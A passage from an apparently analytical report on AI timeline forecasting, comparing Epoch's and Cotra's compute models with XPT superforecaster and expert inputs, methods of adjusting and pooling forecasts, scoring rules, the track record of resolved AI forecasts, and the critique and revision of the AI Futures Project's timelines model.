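| Algorithmic progress per year | 1.6–4.5× | 1.2–1.6× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
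| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Model's probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| Group's own direct answer for 2070 | not asked | 3.75% | 16% |

Epoch's ranges are 80% intervals. The XPT ranges run from the group's median 5th percentile to its median 95th, so they should be wider than Epoch's, but they are much narrower. The expert column is based on only 14 to 19 people, most of whom did not specialise in AI.

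The growth rate of spending affects the result most. Spending grows 2.8-fold in a decade at 11% a year, the top of the superforecasters' range, and 19-fold at 34%, the bottom of Epoch's range. The starting cost hardly affects the result, although Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 suggests that OpenAI had already spent more than $35 million on one run before the tournament closed.

Epoch extrapolated past growth, while many XPT forecasters expected it to slow. XPT teams argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that large technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind had built earlier in 2022. Forecasters who extrapolated the measured rate of algorithmic progress ended up above their group's median, while others replied that such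 fast growth usually falls back toward the average. Epoch also had the advantage of using analyses published after the XPT forecasts closed.

One passage in Hadshar's post gives 35% and 46% for 2070 instead of 53% and 65%. The 35% is the figure from her companion post on Cotra's model, so this is probably a copying error. When she included only people who also answered the final survey, the results were about 54% and 64%, close to those in the table.

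#### Inconsistent judges or a rejected model

The superforecasters' estimate of 3.75% is about one-fourteenth of the 53% that their inputs imply, possibly because they never worked out what their beliefs about spending and algorithms implied. Their other answers show that they could be inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed with a statement that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%, and two extra years cannot explain gaps that large.

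The experts' answers also changed within the same project. During the main tournament, those who later took the final survey gave a median probability of 16.9% to a 15% jump in yearly world output before 2100. In the final survey, their median for the same event was 10%, about two fifths lower, so their view can't have been very firm.

The forecasters may instead have understood their inputs and rejected the model. Hadshar thinks they very likely would not accept its assumptions, and the XPT had no question about how much compute transformative AI would require. The forecasts also concern different events, since the model estimates when developers could afford to train a sufficiently capable AI, while the survey defined transformative AI by that 15% jump in world output. Regulation, slow adoption or work that requires physical machines might prevent a capable AI from producing such growth.

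The 13% that superforecasters gave to AGI by 2070 helps to separate these doubts. If each event in the chain depends on the one before,

0.53 × 0.25 × 0.29 ≈ 0.038

The 0.53 is the model's probability that the compute is affordable. The 0.25 is the implied chance that affordable compute leads to AGI by 2070, and the 0.29 is the implied chance that AGI leads to explosive growth by then. For the experts, the same calculation gives 0.65 × 0.38 × 0.64. This is a rough guide, since medians don't multiply exactly and the events need not form a strict chain. But it shows that a superforecaster could consistently accept 53% and answer 3.75%, though they would need to doubt both that enough compute produces AGI and that AGI produces explosive growth.

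Both explanations probably contribute. The contradictory answers about growth and AGI are errors under any model, but they are much smaller than a factor of fourteen. The rest looks more like disagreement with the model and its definition of success. Researchers could settle this by asking forecasters directly how likely AGI is once enough compute is affordable. Without those answers, the 53% can't be treated as the superforecasters' "real" forecast. Epoch similarly describes the output from its own inputs as an illustration of well-informed extrapolation, not its staff's overall view.

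#### The same forecasts in Cotra's model

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* repeats the exercise with Cotra's model. The superforecasters' inputs move its median forecast for transformative AI from 2050, Cotra's 2020 figure, to about 2090. The probability that it arrives by 2050 falls from 46% to about 20%, and is 32% even with the most aggressive version of their inputs.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
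|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Slow growth in spending again causes most of the delay. The same superforecaster forecasts were more optimistic about algorithms than Cotra's and less optimistic than Epoch's. Part of the difference from Cotra is that the XPT asked about image classification, where she expected faster gains than for transformative AI. The two also measured hardware prices differently, since Cotra used the discounted prices that large companies pay and the XPT asked about retail prices.

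The resulting 35% for 2070 is well below the Direct Approach's 53%. Much of the difference must come from parts of the models that the superforecasters didn't supply, especially the compute requirement. Even so, the two estimates are much closer to each other than either is to 3.75%.

### Adjusting a model's output

A forecaster can also run a model with their own parameters, then adjust the result for what the model leaves out to produce an all-things-considered forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives Lifland's December 2025 figures before and after this adjustment, for the Automated Coder (AC) and for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task.

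| | Model output | Lifland's final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for AC | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile for AC | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence within one year of AC | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within three years of AC | 43% | 60% |

He moved the AC date later mainly because the model could have mistakes or limitations that nobody had noticed. He also thought that a shortage of good training data might slow progress more than the model accounted for. He then adjusted the forecast towards faster progress after AC, because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy, and because companies with abundant AI labour might choose research that needs less compute.

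Lifland's earlier experience encouraged him to adjust the model's output. The project's previous model had given December 2028 for a similar coding milestone, he had chosen 2030, and by late 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But no such AI had arrived, so he was comparing his old forecast with his newer beliefs, not with an outcome. By August 2026, new evidence and changes to the model had made his final median for AC two and a half years earlier, at January 2030. That was earlier than the model's unadjusted output from eight months before.

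Kokotajlo adjusted the model's output less. His intuition was that AC could not be more than five years away, and the model's dates were later than he expected. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly accepted the output, but still gave his intuition some weight. He trusted the model less for the period after AC, because researchers understand that period poorly.

Meehl gave a well-known example of when to overrule a formula. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he has just broken his leg. The broken leg justifies ignoring the formula because it is decisive and the formula doesn't include it. A shortage of training data is the same kind of reason to overrule a model of AI progress, if someone can show that the shortage exists. The possibility that the model contains mistakes is a weaker reason to forecast a later date than the model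 does, because mistakes can also make the model's date too late.

Research on business forecasting finds a similar difference. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose staff could change the output of statistical software. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments helped most, probably because staff made them when they had important information, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less reliable than downward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales. The companies could learn this because they kept both the original and adjusted forecasts and soon knew how much they had sold. The AI Futures Project also publishes both kinds of forecast, but it may wait years for an outcome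 to compare them with.

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic led forecasters to adjust again, and the AI Futures Project released a new forecast to replace its August one. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, a lower probability than the project gives. He also argues that many forecasters were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal pace. A forecaster whose model already includes Anthropic's staff surveys would count some evidence twice by adjusting for all of METR's estimate of the acceleration, because that estimate is partly new evidence and partly another measurement of the same speed-up.

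### Pooling forecasts

The last method treats the model and the judges as separate forecasters and combines their probabilities, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Clemen's 1989 review *Combining forecasts* concluded that combinations are usually more accurate than the individual forecasts, and that a simple average often does about as well as more complicated schemes.

The superforecasters' two figures for 2070 show how much the choice of average can matter. The plain average is

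(53% + 3.75%) / 2 ≈ 28%

The main alternative averages log-odds. A probability of 53% is odds of 1.13 to 1, and 3.75% is odds of 0.039 to 1. Averaging their logarithms is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

√(1.13 × 0.039) ≈ 0.21, or a probability of 17%

Averaging log-odds gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100% than a plain average does. If the superforecasters had answered 0.375%, the plain average would have fallen only to 27%, but the log-odds average would have fallen to 6%. The choice of method matters less when forecasts are closer together. The experts' 65% and 16% combine to 40% with a plain average and 37% with log-odds.

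The result also depends on the weights: the log-odds average is 8% with three quarters of the weight on the direct answer and 33% with three quarters on the model. Companies that forecast sales can base the weights on past accuracy, but neither the Direct Approach nor the superforecasters have a record of predicting transformative AI.

Pooling works best when the forecasts contain different information, and these two do not. The 53% already uses the superforecasters' forecasts of spending and algorithms. If they underestimated spending growth, the error lowers the model's output directly and probably lowers their own answer too. Averaging can't remove an error that both figures share. For two forecasts with equally large errors, averaging reduces the typical error by a factor of

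√((1 + ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. Independent forecasts have a ρ of 0, and averaging them reduces the typical error by 29%. At a ρ of 0.8, the reduction is only 5%.

Using Epoch's own inputs would make the model more independent. With those inputs, it gives 76% for 2070, which combines with 3.75% to give 40% as a plain average or 26% when averaged in log-odds. But 76% is the probability that a training run becomes affordable, while 3.75% is the probability of explosive economic growth, so their average is not the probability of either event. Anyone pooling them would first have to convert the model's output into a probability of explosive growth, and most of the disagreement is about that conversion.

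Independence also affects how confident a combined forecast should be. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) averaged forecasters' log-odds and then moved the result further from 50%. This can improve accuracy because each person knows only part of the evidence. When five people each give 70%, their combined evidence supports a higher figure if they have different reasons, but not if they all relied on the same METR chart.

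The AI Futures Project pools inside its model, where each author's weighted mix of the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods becomes one forecast. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published these final forecasts for AC:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
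| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The average of the three medians is about January 2029, but this hides most of the disagreement: the medians differ by 26 months and the 90% dates by 40 years. Averaging the full probability curves would preserve the chance of a very late date, which matters to anyone planning for both slow and fast progress. The three authors share a model and much of their evidence, so their agreement that an early date is possible shouldn't count as three independent findings.

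### Language models as forecasters

Language models can now supply the judgement. A typical system searches for recent news on a question, gives the articles to a language model and asks for reasons and a probability. The system may repeat this many times and average the answers. It can also run a statistical model and let the language model adjust the result, which combines several of the methods above in one program. Averaging repeated answers mainly removes random variation. If the model misunderstands the question, or the search misses an important article, most of the answers will share the error.

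ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares such systems with people on questions about future events. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on it by 2028, a more optimistic forecast for AI than any other group gave. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's summary gives a very different impression from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the institute also says in its summary that people disagree about how much beating the benchmark would mean.

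## How forecasts did on questions that have resolved

Comparing forecasters, whether people, statistical models or AI systems, requires a way to score their probabilities once the outcomes are known. A single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

### Scoring a probability

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Checking this takes many questions. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to events that happen 70% of the time, a standard statistical test needs about 180 independent questions to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the error. Calibration also isn't enough to make forecasts useful, since someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help people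 decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Two common scores also reward forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. If p is the probability given to an event, and the outcome is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

log loss = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower is better for both, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. XPT superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the tournament's AI experts had given it 8.6%. The last two rows of the table are for comparison.

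| Forecast | Probability | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.5 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Ten times lower than the superforecasters | 0.23% | 0.995 | 6.1 |

The Brier score can't exceed 1, so forecasts of 2.3% and 0.23% get almost the same score. Log loss has no upper limit and penalises extreme confidence in wrong forecasts much more. Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

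The experts did better on this question, but over many similar questions, always forecasting 2.3% would beat always forecasting 8.6% if fewer than about one in twenty of the events happened.

### The XPT's AI questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on them. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

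| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the chances each group gave to a result at least this good, the average for a well-calibrated group should be about 50% over many questions, because it would be too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic. Both groups were well below 50%, and the superforecasters were further below.

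Forecasters were too pessimistic about some technologies but too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Combining forecasts helped a lot. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. The institute also compared participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

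That comparison covers nuclear weapons, energy and other subjects as well as AI. The institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that changed slowly. AI benchmarks in those years fit neither description.

MMLU scores allow a rough test of how extrapolating a trend would have done on an AI question. GPT-3 scored about 44% in May 2020, and DeepMind reported 67.5% for Chinchilla in March 2022, seven months before the tournament closed. An S-shaped curve through those two points, like the one behind the ECI, reaches 87% in June 2024. Several models scored over 86% by 2024, so the curve would have been close, while superforecasters gave a probability of only 7.2% to the score that AI reached. But a straight line through the same points reaches 96% in the same month, and a forecaster in 2022 could not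 have told from two points which curve was right.

Extrapolating a trend is harder for the IMO question because no series of AI scores on full IMO papers existed in 2022. A forecast that assumed no change would have given an AI gold medal almost no chance and scored even worse than the superforecasters did.

### Surveys and Metaculus before 2023

The AI Impacts surveys also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. In 2023, Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2016 median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. For the history essay, the median was 2023, the year in which Alexander judged that AI had managed it.

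The 2022 survey's forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones arrived before their median dates, and researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some had already happened when the survey went out. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, which the median forecasts had put four to ten years away.

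Alexander also reports that no milestone arrived later than researchers expected in 2022, but none could have been late by 2023, because the earliest median date in that survey was 2024. The eight very early arrivals are better evidence. If the researchers were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should eventually arrive before their 10% dates, but eight had done so within a year or so.

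Alexander suspects that researchers choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable for a task's difficulty and give much the same answer whenever they are asked. In the six years between surveys, the median date for a milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if researchers had repeated the same waiting times.

#### The AI Progress tournament

Metaculus has asked about AI since at least December 2018, when it began a year-long tournament with the AI Index, a project that tracks AI data. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), participants made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions, and the crowd's average Brier score on those that had resolved was 0.146. A forecaster who always gave the actual outcome a 62% chance would get the same score. The crowd clearly did better than guessing, though many of the questions were still open.

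The larger AI Progress tournament grew out of a 2019 commission from Open Philanthropy. It offered prize money and had 111 questions, due to resolve between six months and more than six years ahead. In a post for Open Philanthropy, Javier Prieto analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023, and he presents the conclusions as his own rather than Open Philanthropy's. The questions covered benchmark records, computing hardware, numbers of research papers and economic measures such as technology companies' market value. He scored Metaculus' weighted crowd forecast as it stood when each question closed.

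Most answers were numbers, so participants gave a probability curve over a range of values. Metaculus' log score compares the height of that curve at the true value with a flat curve that treats every value as equally likely. Higher scores are better, and each extra point means the forecast put twice as much probability near the true value. The crowd's average score on the AI questions was 0.70, which means it put about 1.6 times as much probability near the true value as the flat curve did. The average across all of Metaculus' numerical questions was 2.17, or 4.5 times as much. About 70% of the AI forecasts beat the flat curve.

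A Metaculus employee objected that the comparison with the rest of the site was unfair, because many AI questions closed over a year before they resolved, which is unusual there. Among the AI questions, Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the gap between closing and resolution grew, but few gaps were much longer than two years. Accuracy also didn't depend on the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100.

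Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias toward fast or slow progress. The topics did differ:

| Topic | Direction of error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark records | Underestimated progress |
| Computing hardware | Overestimated progress |
| Number of research papers | Overestimated growth |
| Economic measures | Slightly overestimated, within the range of chance |

The hardware result is weak evidence about AI. Some questions were about the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the biggest misses came from a temporary rise in graphics-card prices that Prieto attributes to the pandemic and cryptocurrency miners. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far off, with the true value more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

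Prieto compared the crowd with a flat curve, which is easier to beat than a trend. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how good a trend would have needed to be. Suppose a forecaster uses past data to decide which half of the allowed range will contain the answer, puts 95% of the probability there and is right 19 times out of 20. The average score is

0.95 × log₂(1.9) + 0.05 × log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.71

which matches the crowd. If the forecaster is right only nine times out of ten and says 90%, the score falls to 0.53. A trend that reliably picked the correct half of the range would therefore have done about as well as the crowd, but only a recalculation question by question could show whether such trends existed.

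Alexander reports that the forecaster Vasco Grilo compared Metaculus's forecasts on yes-or-no questions with Laplace's rule of succession, which uses only how often something has happened before. If an event has not occurred in any of n past periods, the rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of occurring in the next one. Metaculus beat the rule by 0.88 on 56 AI questions and by 1.25 on all 1,373 questions, so its advantage was about 30% smaller on AI. Alexander describes the AI advantage as about half as big, which exaggerates the difference.

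### Results from 2025 and 2026

LEAP was designed to run for years, so few of its questions have resolved. Its fourth survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, asked for the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive-programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, reaching the 2030 forecast years early. The question counts the highest score, so the answer for 2026 will be at least 33%.

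However, the test had only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the institute's post. The best models had solved one each when the survey opened, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to two problems, three too few. A score of 5 out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The question also counts the highest score across changing sets of problems, so a later, lower score doesn't replace a lucky one.

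Extrapolating a trend would have done somewhat better than the experts, but not reliably. In June 2025, the benchmark's creators found that no model could solve any hard problem without outside tools. A straight line from 0% in June to 7% (1 out of 15) in November reaches 24% by the end of 2026. If the best model had solved two problems in November instead of one, the line would have reached 47%. This calculation also ignores differences between the sets of problems.

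#### The survey for 2025

In the 2025 round of the open survey, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2030. That round also asked for predictions about the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 people, mostly through X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, and Cybench consists of cybersecurity competition problems. On RE-Bench, a strong human solution scores 1.

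| Measure | Best at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results well, except on Cybench, and slightly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Every median in the table was much closer to the result than a no-change forecast would have been. The forecasters were unusually bullish about AI, which may have helped them avoid the XPT forecasters' mistake.

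A trend is harder to compare with the crowd's forecasts because most of the benchmarks were new. The OSWorld paper reported a best score of 12.2% in April 2024. If the 24.5% record dates from the end of that year, an S-shaped curve through the two scores reaches about 51% at the end of 2025, which is less accurate than the crowd's 60%. If the record dates from October, just two months earlier, the curve reaches about 65%, which is more accurate than the crowd's forecast.

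The survey's forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Many respondents expected it to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was also too low, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the three companies' combined figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, and even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. Cotra, who came third in the survey, also underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion, and reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on most of the benchmarks. Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, underestimated progress on benchmarks and slightly overestimated economic growth.

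Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' skill, but they show that a forecaster can be on the right side of 50% on two questions out of three and still score poorly.

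#### AI systems against superforecasters

ForecastBench is a rare case with both a published trend extrapolation and a human forecast for the same kind of milestone. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended a straight line through AI systems' scores and estimated that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The superforecasters' median date for AI beating their score was 2028.

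In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which no AI system except one anonymous entry had done before.

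The date projected from the trend was within about four months of this result. The superforecasters' forecast looks too late, but "beat" is a harder standard than "match", and the data are stronger evidence that AI systems matched superforecasters than that they beat them. The comparison also relies on superforecasters' predictions that the institute last collected in 2024. The institute adjusts statistically for the different questions that people and AI systems answered, but this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

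The most recent broad assessment, Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), is less formal. It compares forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. He finds that leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and that advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

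In March 2025, Todd published his own figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026, and they were already too slow as well. He underestimated progress even though he was extending a trend, as would anyone who used METR's seven-month doubling time during the same period. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare and how, so his ranking of the groups is a reasonable impression rather than a measurement.

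### How much evidence there is

In most of these results, forecasters underestimated AI benchmark progress, but there were fewer independent tests than questions, because one discovery can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Reasoning models, for example, improved results in mathematics, coding and science together, so a forecaster who didn't anticipate them was wrong about all three.

The four XPT results could be strong evidence of poor calibration or little evidence of it, depending on how correlated they are, which nobody has measured. If they were independent, a well-calibrated group would have only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of averaging 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, and about a 1-in-25 chance of averaging 24.6% or less, as the experts did. If a single cause determined all four, those chances would be 9.7% and 24.6%.

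Larger sets have the same problem. When every pair of n questions has errors with correlation ρ, the average error is about as informative as it would be from

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent questions. With 69 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine. Running more questions about the same year adds little, while spreading them over many years helps more, because new surprises have time to occur.

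The choice of benchmarks also makes forecasters look more prone to underestimating progress. Question writers need a test that is still in use and far from saturated, and they tend to choose one that people are excited about. AI developers concentrate on the same tests. From 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an experiment in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated results such as those on MATH, where the true scores were in "the far right tail" of their forecasts. In the experiment's first year, progress fell short of expectations on only one benchmark, which measured whether image classifiers could resist pictures altered to fool them. That problem attracted much less commercial effort. Questions about neglected problems might have made forecasters look too optimistic.

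Almost all of the evidence comes from forecasts of less than three years. ForecastBench's results are even more short-term. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest time spans. Early results on long-range questions also tend to be misleading. If people forecast when something will happen, the events that come early are scored first, and those that come late stay open for years.

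So far, short-range accuracy has been little help in judging whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the XPT, short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. In the survey for 2025, people who expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores while disagreeing about whether that progress will lead to AGI. The XPT's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

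The recorded outcomes are less certain than they look. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so the survey's question about it had no answer. Epoch AI first reported 66.3% as the OSWorld result and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the crowd's error. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher. As with LEAP's question about time horizons, the answer depended partly on what evaluators chose to run.

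Some questions are worded ambiguously, and testing can't settle how to interpret them. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a 60% chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or "substantially assist" in solving one, by 2040. Two mathematicians could agree on everything an AI contributed to a proof and still disagree about whether the help was substantial.

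In another LEAP question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that reality most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as the probability of that scenario, then corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The two interpretations have to be scored differently. If 30% of the panel chooses the rapid scenario in 2030, a forecast of 23% for the share is off by seven percentage points, but a probability of 23% would be scored against a yes-or-no outcome.

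## How one model was criticised, graded and revised

Most resolved questions concern benchmark scores a year or two ahead, so they provide little evidence about a model that forecasts when AI will automate research. Before that date, reviewers can still check the model's formulas and code for mistakes, and anyone can compare its near-term predictions with events. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have had both kinds of check since April 2025. Correcting mistakes delayed the forecast dates by years, and new evidence then moved them earlier again.

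### The first model and its critic

The project released its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, with a timelines model to support the dates. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, had slipped to 2028 during the project. Others on the team had later medians, some in the early 2030s. They kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo considered it the single most likely year, which comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast case, at roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

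The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder (SC), a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder (AC). An SC would be as productive as a leading AI company that had 30 copies of each of its programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons to the level an SC might need, and allowed for AI speeding up research along the way. In 45% of its simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

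In June 2025, the writer titotal published a long critique that concentrated on this curve. If the first doubling takes d months, all the later ones together take a finite time:

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, whatever its starting value. titotal objected that the measured horizon, which is supposed to tie the model to evidence, barely affects the predicted date.

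The starting horizon has only a weak effect on the forecast date. If the first doubling takes 143 days, METR's rate for 2024 models, the curve reaches a work-year of 2,000 hours in 32 months from a one-hour horizon and in 43 months from a one-second horizon. Cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 3,600 therefore delays the milestone by less than a year, compared with more than four and a half years if the doubling time were constant.

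titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's older results badly and that quite different curves could be drawn through the same points. Running the example backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour horizon in February 2025, illustrates both complaints. The curve passes through four minutes in early 2023, just when OpenAI released GPT-4 with about that horizon. But it passes through two seconds in late 2016, more than two years before GPT-2 reached that level. Someone who looked only at recent models would think the fit was excellent.

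Lifland replied that forecasters should be allowed to adjust parameters by intuition, and that the model was the "least bad" one available. He also wanted readers to see the reasoning behind the scenario's dates. That is a good reason to publish a model, and titotal could test this one only because its workings were public, but it is a weaker reason to accept the curve. There are theoretical reasons to expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, but they don't imply that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before, or that this shortening should start in 2025.

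### Why the replacement gave later dates

The project replaced the model in December 2025. At its median settings, the old model gave SC in January 2027 with the accelerating curve and September 2028 with constant doublings. The new one gives December 2031, which is 3.25 to 5 years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Effect on the SC date |
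|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before SC | 2 years later |
| New parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year later |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year later |

The first change has two parts. The old model had no penalty for ideas getting harder to find, so an AI that doubled research output would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. The authors say they hadn't noticed this assumption. With the penalty set to the middle of the range in Kwa's model and everything else held constant, growth would return to its original rate once software had become 2.9 times as efficient.

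The other part concerns how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In the old model, an AI halfway to SC, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, gave half the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If an SC made research five times as fast, an AI at the halfway point would make it √5, or about 2.2, times as fast. The new model gives much smaller speed-ups for this period. About half of the difference came from a bug in the old code, and the rest from the new model's less optimistic method.

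These repairs changed the authors' views more than any new evidence about AI had. Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from measured 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected. Reviewers could have corrected up to three of the five years in April 2025, without new evidence, if they had found the missing penalty, the flaws in the intermediate speed-ups and the omission of experiment compute.

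But the largest repair also depended on the speed-up from AI that can do only part of the work, which nobody had measured well. Soon after the release, Kokotajlo commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that he was eager for real data on this speed-up to compare with the model's predictions.

### Four forecasts in eleven months

The table gives the authors' final medians, after their adjustments to the model's output. It lists AC separately from the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can also match the best people at choosing research directions. A dash marks a milestone that the update's main forecasts didn't cover.

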